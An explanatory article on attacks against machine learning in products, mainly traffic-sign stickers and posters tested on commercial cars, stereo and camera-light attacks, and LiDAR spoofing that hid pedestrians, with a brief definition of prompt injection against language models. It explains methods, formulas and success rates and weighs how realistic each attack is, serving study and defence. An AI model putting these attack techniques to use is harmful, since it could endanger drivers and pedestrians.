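# Attacks on machine learning in everyday products: which remain in the laboratory, and why

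## How machine learning opens new ways to attack a product

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning system is software that learns its rules from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from old mail which messages to block, and a camera in a car learns from labelled photographs to recognise stop signs. Similar components are now used in phones, speakers, identity checks and factories. Because all these systems learn their rules from examples, an attacker can often find inputs on which the rules fail, or can alter the rules during training.

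*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces research on attacking machine learning to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that they could evade the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to evade neural networks, the family of models behind most modern image recognition. By July 2024 a single preprint server held more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted since 2021. Few of the attack methods in this research are known to have been used against a real victim.

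### From the lens to the brakes, and back to the supplier

A camera behind a car's windscreen produces a picture, which the computer receives as a grid of numbers. A neural network turns the grid into a list of detections, each with a box around part of the picture, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. A planning module uses the list to predict where other road users are heading and choose a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a critical survey) that each module relies on the output of the one before it. A planner that depends on one camera cannot catch a wrong label, so the mistake can affect how the car steers and brakes.

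Fooling a model often does not lead to harm. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) imagines an attacker who makes a car's vision model mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop, because its radar detects crossing traffic or because its designers forbade it to cross blind junctions at speed. If there is a driver, they can also brake. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots, and they state that success against one component does not guarantee harm from the whole system. A car's software also tracks objects from frame to frame, so a wrong label that lasts for a single frame tends to disappear, but one that persists may reach the planner and be given more weight.

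An attack succeeds at the model level when it makes the model produce a wrong output, and at the system level when it changes what the whole product does. Researchers have mostly measured success at the model level. Of the 63 works that *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) covers, 90.5% tested a component by itself and only 25.4% tested the driving system in some form (a few did both). This is probably largely because a component test needs neither a vehicle nor a driving simulator. Four years later, Khan and colleagues still list limited real-world testing among the field's gaps.

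An attacker can also start much earlier. The network learned from photographs that the carmaker may not have collected or labelled itself. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that most organisations find collecting and labelling data difficult and expensive, so they rely on public or commercial datasets. Many developers also adapt a pre-trained model from a public repository. An engineer then compresses the model to fit a small on-board computer, and academic work has shown that this compression can trigger behaviour that someone hid in the model beforehand.

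All the points at which someone can influence a system or learn something from it make up its attack surface. For the camera, and for a car that also carries a voice or text assistant, it looks roughly like this:

| Where | What an attacker could do there | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the lens | Place or alter an object so that the model misreads it | Evasion |
| The sensor | Send light or signals that distort the measurement | Evasion |
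| The step that combines several sensors | Deceive two or more sensors together, so that their readings agree | Evasion |
| The finished model | Submit many inputs and record the answers | Model extraction, or preparation for evasion |
| Text that an on-board language model reads | Plant instructions in it | Prompt injection |
| The training data | Insert or relabel examples | Poisoning, including backdoors |
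| The supplier of the model or its software | Deliver a model with altered parameters or malicious code | Backdoor, or ordinary malware |

### The kinds of attack

Evasion means altering the input to a trained model so that it makes a mistake, without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Often a person would notice little or no change in it, but the change can also be obvious. For example, a sticker on a road sign can serve an attacker if passers-by think nothing of it.

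Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns, for instance by adding photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit". Crude poisoning tends to be easy to detect because it lowers the model's accuracy on routine tests. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a yellow square stuck to the sign. It is harder to detect because the model performs normally without the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the usual backdoor attack demands more of the attacker than other attacks do, because the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input, where the trigger must appear.

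Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of the user's. This is possible because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text joined in one input.

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. The copy may be worth stealing for its own sake, but Lohn thinks it matters more that a copy makes every other attack easier to prepare.

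That last point concerns how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack he knows the model's internals in full, while in a black-box attack he does not. Researchers often grant themselves white-box access to test a system against the worst case, so their results are weak evidence of what an outsider could manage. One of an outsider's two main routes is to query the model and adjust his input according to the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That number is trivial for an online service that answers anybody, but large for a camera in a moving car if every query requires another drive past the sign.

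The other route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker designs the input on a model he can inspect, called the surrogate, and then uses it on a different model. This can work because models that learn the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between their categories, but the attack is less effective on the second model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested this with two networks that read handwritten digits. Examples designed on one network made the other err 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples designed on the target network itself.

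### Why a patch seldom helps

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the code. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, and an attacker exploits the gap. The maker then corrects the line and sends out an update. When a car's neural network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, there may be no faulty line to correct, because the program does the arithmetic its programmers intended. The error comes from the numbers that training produced, and there may be millions of them, so nobody can tell which are wrong.

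*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), classes a vulnerability as an AI vulnerability if it emerges only because of machine learning, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without it. By this test, some attacks that involve AI models exploit software vulnerabilities. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The files were real malware of a conventional kind, and exploited a storage format that lets code run when a user loads the model. Smith and Ingram argue that someone who already has access to a system will often find such attacks more practical than mathematical ones.

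Attacks on the learned rule differ in that the attacker need not break into anything. To show how little they require, Lohn used a photograph of Healy Hall, a spired building at Georgetown University, which a common image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. Lohn then used published techniques and a free online processor to compute changes to the image that a person would struggle to see. The classifier labelled the altered image a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

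Adversarial training is the closest equivalent to a software patch. Developers generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and train the model on them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit-reading network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network still misread more than one in six, whereas a software patch is expected to close a hole completely. Adversarial training also usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and that another team got past thirteen published defences. The same paper describes building a model that both resists evasion and stays accurate as an open problem.

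The product can still be defended. In the stop-sign case, the radar and the driver protect the car without repairing the model, and Lohn expects most robustness to come from protections outside the model.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier, a very simple model, shows where the weakness can come from. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the inputs are the brightness values, between 0 and 1, of the 10,000 pixels in a 100-by-100 picture. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. A total above zero means "stop sign", and one picture scores +1.

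An attacker who knows the weights now moves every pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction, darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each pixel takes only a sliver off the score, but all the slivers point the same way:

0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2

The score falls from +1 to −1, and the classifier no longer identifies a stop sign. No pixel has changed by more than 2% of its range, about five levels on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image.

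Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift from random noise is 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's. A maker could therefore test the classifier on any number of grainy pictures without finding the problem.

This argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who write the shift in general as ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs. The more inputs there are, the smaller the change to each one needs to be, as long as the weights do not shrink in proportion. When they tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They needed a visible change of 0.25 to each pixel, partly because the images have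 only 784 pixels, but people can still read the digits easily.

An attacker with white-box access to a deep network can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the network's answer worse, then change all the pixels slightly at once. Goodfellow and colleagues used one such step to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, altering each pixel by no more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because, despite the nonlinear functions between their layers, they behave too much like linear ones.

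The evidence for that explanation is mixed. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the one-step method succeeds on multi-layer networks with random weights, which supports the theory but does not cover trained networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised a way to compute exactly where a network bends along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it around test images and found that several real networks violated the theory's core assumption. They also found that a set of networks trained for robustness bent less than the others, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames linearity. The attacks work on both linear and deep models, but the sum above is exact for linear models and best taken as an intuition for deep ones.

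It also assumes that the attacker sets every pixel. An attacker at the roadside can alter the sign but can't control every pixel, because distance, angle, weather and lens also affect the image that reaches the network.

### Four stages of evidence

Because so much can go wrong between the calculation and the road, it matters how far anyone has shown a given attack to work. Four stages cover most cases:

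1. On a model alone, usually with digital files.
2. In a physical trial, with real objects and sensors but equipment that the researchers set up themselves.
3. On a product on sale.
4. In use by real attackers.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, reached the third stage in 2019, when it showed a small sticker on the road making a Tesla veer. An attack reaches the last stage, "in the wild", when it is used against people or organisations that did not agree to a test. For example, in 2020 people wore masks or presented deepfakes to the identity-check company ID.me to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

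MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, grades attacks in a similar way in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the catalogue by these levels to separate emerging threats from mature ones. Four stages are more useful for consumer products because they distinguish fooling a camera on a test bench from fooling a car as sold. MITRE ATT&CK, the organisation's older catalogue of conventional hacking, is stricter and accepts only techniques observed in real operations, not those "only seen in a lab".

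Within any stage, researchers usually quote the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect. This rate is meaningful only if the reader knows what counted as a trial. Suppose that a sticker on a stop sign makes a car's camera system misread the sign in 80% of frames, and that the car films the sign for three seconds at 30 frames a second. The car still gets 18 correct readings, which may be enough for it to stop. The attack would then succeed in 80% of frames but might never succeed over a whole journey.

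An attack "remains academic" if there is no well-documented public case of its use in the wild. DSIT's researchers complained that suitable real-world cases were scarce, and the 23 they assembled mix actual incidents with proofs of concept. Victims may keep quiet or never learn why a system failed, and public records of incidents are incomplete. Some attacks that count as academic by this definition may therefore already have happened without being publicly reported.

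## Stickers that hide traffic signs from cars

One of the best-known attacks on machine vision is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed the stickers to make an image classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier misread the sign in every picture they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, and a person drove the car. The experiment did not include a self-driving car, although technology magazines reported that stickers could confuse one.

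### How a printed pattern survives the road

As a car approaches a sign, the sign's size, angle and lighting in the picture keep changing, so a pattern computed for one photograph tends to stop working. A camera may also miss very faint changes to the sign, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), these problems led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a threat.

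Attackers can get round this problem by optimising the pattern for many views at once. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs at various distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial variations in cropping and brightness. They searched for a single pattern that misled the classifier on average across all these images. They also penalised colours that printers reproduce inaccurately and confined the changes to patches that look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

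*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the general form of this method, known as expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

E[ J( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

Here x is the picture of the sign, t is a random change of view, f is the model, y is the label the attacker wants, and J measures how far the model's answer is from that label. E is the average over all changes of view. At each step the computer draws a few random views, works out which adjustment would bring the model's answer closer to y on average, and makes it.

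The stickers fooled a classifier, which only has to name a sign in a picture already cropped to it. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. The box a detector draws around the sign is never quite accurate, so the pattern sits in a slightly different place within the box each time. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original team's videos. Both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of the same four researchers, presented attacks that fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, although the attacks required large changes.

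### Three attacks on four cars

Over the next few years researchers published better patterns, but they rarely tested them on a car that anyone could buy, and never on more than one model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from among the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers call them C1 to C4 because they had agreed with the manufacturers not to name them.

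Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had hidden a real sign from models other than the one used to design them. The first, RP2, is a later version of the stop-sign sticker method, adapted for detectors. Zhao and colleagues published the second, SIB, in 2019. Jia and colleagues published the third, FTE, in 2022, after it had fooled one unnamed commercial car. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors and checked them on research models. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE were about as strong as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB was stronger (84.5%, against 60.5% for the original).

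Carmakers keep their software closed, so the team had to use transfer attacks, designing the patterns on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The patterns targeted stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limits, and C2 recognizes both. These five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two surrogates, give 30 combinations.

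The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving past each sign three times at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the right sign on every run. The other two hid a stop sign from C2 every time, one using RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLO v5. C2 correctly identified all the altered speed limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer to unfamiliar models.

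The published transfer rates predicted these results poorly, so an attacker relying on them would probably have picked the wrong method. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises partly because earlier researchers mostly counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past it. They also tested each combination only three times. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%), so some of the 28 combinations that failed may work occasionally. Probably few do, since all 84 runs of those combinations failed. Wang and colleagues write that testing each car already took more than two hours, and that with many more runs the light would have changed too much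 for a fair comparison.

They estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because they counted all sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and assumed that every model in a brand behaves like the one they drove. They also did not test at night or in rain.

### How a car keeps a sign in memory

While testing, Wang and colleagues noticed that C2 kept displaying a stop sign until the car had passed the sign. To measure how long each car retains a sign, they parked the car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds on every run, while C1 did not retain it at all. In the cars that retained the signs, a stop sign stayed on the display until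 the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared as the car passed it. Ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for at most three seconds.

Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The car stores a sign with its position and discards it only after passing that position. This is sensible because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards and a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view. It also makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier, because an attacker must deceive the car at every moment when it could detect and store a real sign, but needs to succeed only once to make a false one appear.

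Suppose a car has ten such moments on its approach, with independent outcomes. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment must work all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fake sign that the car accepts only 10% of the time at each moment needs to be accepted just once. The car rejects it all ten times with the same probability, 0.9¹⁰, so the fake succeeds about 65% of the time. Over the whole approach, the hiding attack works only about half as often as the fake sign, even though it is nine times as likely to work at each moment.

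Treating the ten outcomes as independent is a simplification. Successive frames look alike, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If all ten outcomes were always the same, the two probabilities would be 90% and 10%. The probabilities for a real car should lie somewhere between these figures and the ones above.

Wang and colleagues built the same reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

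SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

The distance d from which the model normally detects the sign is divided into n equal stretches, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The exponent is therefore the number of separate chances the car has to store the sign in each stretch, and ∏ multiplies the results for all the stretches together. A pattern that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half averages 50% over all frames. It scores 0% as a hiding attack, because the car has already stored the sign before the pattern starts to work, and 100% as an appearing attack.

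To apply the measures, the team printed the three attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The table shows how well each attack hid a stop sign from the model used to design it, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

| Attack | Sign hidden, average over frames | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Sign hidden for the whole approach (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
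| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

A hiding attack fails if it is weak over even one stretch of the car's approach to the sign. On six models that the attacks were not designed for, the three hiding attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but their SysHA was only 12.6%. SIB also has an appearing version, which scored 64.2% on the same six models, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version. One published technique for making fake signs work over a wider range of distances raised the average over frames by 22%, but it raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern was already almost certain to succeed at least once.

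Memory cannot be the whole explanation for the failures on the roof. C1 retained nothing in the parked test, yet it still displayed the stop sign despite all six patterns. C2, the only car the attacks fooled, does have the memory. Wang and colleagues call the memory design one potential major factor, but they don't explain why C2 is vulnerable or why the vulnerability is limited to stop signs.

Their formula also suggests that the low test speed made the attack harder. A car that can detect a sign from 40 metres has about 18 seconds to detect it at 5 mph, but only 3 seconds at 30 mph. If the car gets one chance per second and the attack works 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden on 15% of the slow approaches and 73% of the faster ones. The speed limit on the roof prevented a test of this at higher speeds. The low success rate is good evidence that the attack usually fails against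 cars moving slowly past a sign on a sunny day, but weaker evidence that it fails in ordinary traffic.

### Signs that are not there

If a false sign has to succeed only once, it should work well against real cars, and in one recent test it did. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to generate pictures that look like graffiti or advertisements to people but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and drove two commercial cars past them on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario. The posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and, for one of the cars, a "children crossing" sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

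Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study, and they cleared each car's memory between runs. Making a sign appear is easier than hiding one, so the 97% does not mean that attacks have become fifteen times better since that study.

A wrong speed limit on a display also does not by itself cause an accident. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older patterns, including SIB's, because it recognised them too late to react. The posters' disguise is also imperfect. Of 121 people who looked at the pictures, 21% thought they saw a real sign, which is low enough for an attacker, but only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

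Software that searches the image for suspicious patches offers little protection so far. One defence, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model it protected then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, preserved recognition of 97% of genuine signs but let through 83% of the attacks. Ma and colleagues found that people recognise a stop sign mainly by its text, whereas the models rely more on shape and colour. They suggest training models to give more weight to the text, so that an attacker would have to print something people also recognise as a sign.

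### Stripes and flashing light

Patterns can also distort a car's estimate of distance. Some vehicles, drones and robots carry two cameras side by side. The software looks for the same point in the left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Distance is inversely proportional to this shift, so nearer objects shift more. A repeating pattern can make the software match the wrong points, because one stripe looks like the next. If the stripes repeat every 20 pixels and the true shift is 40, then shifts of 20 and 60 fit equally well. A shift of 20 would double the estimated distance, and a shift of 60 would reduce it by a third.

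Researchers at the University of Florida projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a car's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger automatic braking, according to the university's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The team used a real vehicle at a closed test site and found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. The university's account gives no success rates. According to the university, an ordinary fence can have the same effect, so manufacturers have a reason to fix the problem even if nobody attacks. The team's remedy for conventional software recognises repeating patterns and stops the program from choosing a wrong match.

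Printed versions take more work than the principle suggests. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch that only repeated a pattern had almost no effect: the software estimated that an object 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. The patches worked only after the researchers also optimised the spacing. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage that covers an entire object and blends it into the background of the depth estimate. In tests with a full set of driving software, it caused the system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. An attacker would have to wrap the whole obstacle, which is much more conspicuous than adding a sticker.

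Light can spoil the picture before any model receives it. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, some short and some long, and merge them so that both bright and dark areas come out clearly. The method relies on steady lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a rapidly flashing lamp at such cameras. Some exposures caught more of the lamp's light than others, so the merged picture came out wrong. On some cameras, the added light made the picture dark.

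They tried this on a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. With the lamp 3 metres away, the area around a traffic cone went severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing the planned path. In simulation, the lamp had little effect by day, and at night its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance that a car at 30 mph covers in less than a second. Merging exposures may not be the whole cause of the darkening, since a comparison camera that takes single exposures darkened severely in more than a quarter of frames. For cameras that merge exposures, Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure that disagrees with the rest. In their test software, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, but they could not try it inside a commercial camera.

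### The cheaper ways to hide a sign

Wang and colleagues review the earlier attacks on sign recognition and list speeding, missed stops and sudden braking as potential hazards. They cite no case of malicious use on a road. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a driver whose car misses a sign will probably blame the car.

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or take it down. This takes a few minutes and perhaps a spanner, and it works on any camera and on human drivers too. A printed pattern costs little more in materials, and Ma and colleagues needed only 27 minutes of computation on a single data-centre processor for their method and 47 for SIB. The bigger drawback is that the pattern may not work. Only 2 of the 30 combinations on the parking roof worked, and an attacker at a junction does not know which model of car will come next.

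A sticker is harder to notice than a missing stop sign, which is obvious to anyone who knows the junction. A few more marks on a dirty sign may stay there for months. But people can still read the stickered sign, so an attentive driver will stop. Ismail (2026) also points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car can still brake for cross traffic, even with a sticker or a bag on the sign.

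An attacker who wants cars to detect a false sign could simply put up a copy of a genuine one, which needs no optimisation and should work on every car that reads signs. Ma and colleagues respond that a poster resembling street art breaks no traffic rule and attracts less suspicion. Their method therefore suits an attacker who wants to affect cars that read signs without disturbing human drivers, and is willing to test the poster on the right model first.

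## Lasers aimed at robotaxi sensors, and the traffic cones people use instead

A printed sign deceives only cameras, but a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) usually also carries LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025), every fully self-driving vehicle with a permit for California's public roads has at least one LiDAR sensor on its roof.

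The sensor sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The distance to whatever the light hit is

d = c × Δt / 2

where Δt is the delay and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds has covered 30 metres, so the object is about 15 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions and produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots, which the car's software sorts into cars, people and walls.

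### How foreign light adds or erases an object

A simple LiDAR registers when light arrives, but not where it came from. If an attacker's pulse is stronger than the true echo, the sensor uses the attacker's pulse to calculate distance. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes two early demonstrations of this attack, which researchers call LiDAR spoofing. Petit and colleagues relayed a LiDAR's own pulses back to it from another place, which put false points into the sensor's point cloud. A relay has to receive a pulse before it can return one, so the false points can't appear closer than the attacker. Shin and colleagues later placed points very near the car.

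To do that, an attacker has to fire early. Suppose he stands 100 metres away and wants a false wall to appear 20 metres in front of the car. The false echo must arrive 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, but his light takes 333 nanoseconds to reach the car. He must therefore fire 200 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does, which is possible only if he can predict when the next pulse will come and where it will point. This is called a synchronized attack. With the same knowledge he can erase an object by moving its points far into the distance or so close that the sensor discards them.

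High-frequency removal is a cruder way to erase objects and requires no prediction. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that one lands in almost every measurement. The dots that made up a pedestrian scatter to random distances, and the software no longer detects a person there.

Newer sensors have two features that make these attacks harder. Timing randomization varies the moment of each pulse, so the attacker in the example no longer knows when to fire. This defeats synchronized attacks but not high-frequency removal, which does not rely on timing. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor appears to send its pulses in pairs, change the gap between them each time, and accept an echo only if the gap matches.

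Rapid pulses sometimes match the gap by luck. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, give the chance of success in the ideal case as

min(1, Tα / TA)

where Tα is the timing error that the sensor tolerates and TA is the time between the attacker's pulses. If the sensor tolerates 50 nanoseconds and the pulses come 1,000 nanoseconds apart, 5% of the false echoes get through. To get all of them through, the attacker would have to fire 20 times as fast, and at such rates the laser overheats and loses power. Sato and colleagues got round this by firing fast only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which lets the laser rest for most of each rotation.

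Manufacturers could make the fingerprint harder to match by adding pulses, but this would either expose people's eyes to more laser power or shorten the sensor's range. They introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, so any protection against attackers is a by-product.

### From a crawling car to 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues presented their work at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Their trials tested targets moving at up to 60 km/h and attackers up to 110 metres away. Most earlier physical trials used a stationary sensor, and none had a target moving faster than 5 km/h or an attacker more than 15 metres away.

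An attacker at that range first has to find the sensor. An object detector working on ordinary camera pictures recognised a LiDAR at 5 metres but failed every time at 10. The team used an infrared camera instead, which picks up the light that the LiDAR itself emits, and had a motor turn the attacking lasers to follow it. The motor has to be precise, because a small error in angle grows with distance. For an error of a tenth of a degree, the miss is

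110 m × tan 0.1° ≈ 0.19 m

or 19 centimetres. The team made up for such errors mainly with width, using two beams that they list as 60 centimetres across. When they tried a single beam through a smaller lens at 60 km/h, it erased only 61% of a pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres, compared with 97% for the full device.

Delay also affects the aim, and more so as the car gets closer. A car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. If its path passes 4 metres to the side of the device, then at 110 metres the car is moving almost straight towards the device, and a delay of a tenth of a second puts the beam off by only 6 centimetres. At 20 metres, the same delay puts it off by about 33 centimetres.

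For the high-speed trials, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private test road, towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane. The attacking device stood 10 metres behind the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and recorded what an object detector found in the sensor's data. At 60 km/h, with a Livox Horizon sensor, the attack hid the pedestrian 100% of the time when the car was 70 to 30 metres away, and 96% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, the detector found him every time between 40 and 10 metres. The car's braking distance at that speed is 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres cannot stop before reaching him.

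The 96% figure is based on little data. The car covers those last 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the sensor makes ten scans a second, four runs produce about 24 scans, and the pedestrian was probably detected in one of them. A single detection may be enough to make a car brake, or its tracking software may discard it as a glitch. The trial can't show which would happen, because no software was driving the car.

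The results were weaker against a sensor with fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128. Indoors, the modified attack had erased all the points in the area it targeted. On the road at 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The attack may not have caused even those misses, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without any attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their receiver, which often failed to detect the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the attack.

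### The crash at walking pace

The team tested how a self-driving vehicle would respond using a different machine, a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, a popular open-source driving program. It carried an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. In one test, it drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres short when there was no attack, but drove into the dummy when attacked. In another test, the attackers projected a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

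This is a rare system-level success in this field. But a human drove the car in the fast trials, and the car moved slowly in the closed-loop trials, in which software reacted to the false data. Nobody has reported a test that combines high speed, self-driving software and a modern sensor with fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues think that a crash at speed is very likely to be feasible, and they see no major technical obstacle to using the device on public roads. They concede that robotaxi companies may have defences of their own, and they warned several companies before publishing. Their inference seems sound for a vehicle like the one they tested, but much weaker for a commercial robotaxi, whose software and other sensors they did not test.

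The Autoware vehicle used a fixed rule, not a neural network, to group neighbouring points in the point cloud into obstacles. The attack still worked because it corrupts the measurement before any program, learned or hand-written, interprets it, so retraining a model would not have helped.

### Mirrors and missing landmarks

An attacker can also mislead a LiDAR without emitting any light. If a pulse hits a mirror, bounces to a wall and returns by the same route, the sensor still assumes a straight path, and it measures

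d = (LiDAR to mirror) + (mirror to wall)

If a mirror is 6 metres away and a wall is 5 metres from the mirror, the sensor places a dot 11 metres away, directly behind the mirror, even if nothing is there. If the mirror deflects the light so that none returns, the sensor does not detect whatever is behind the mirror.

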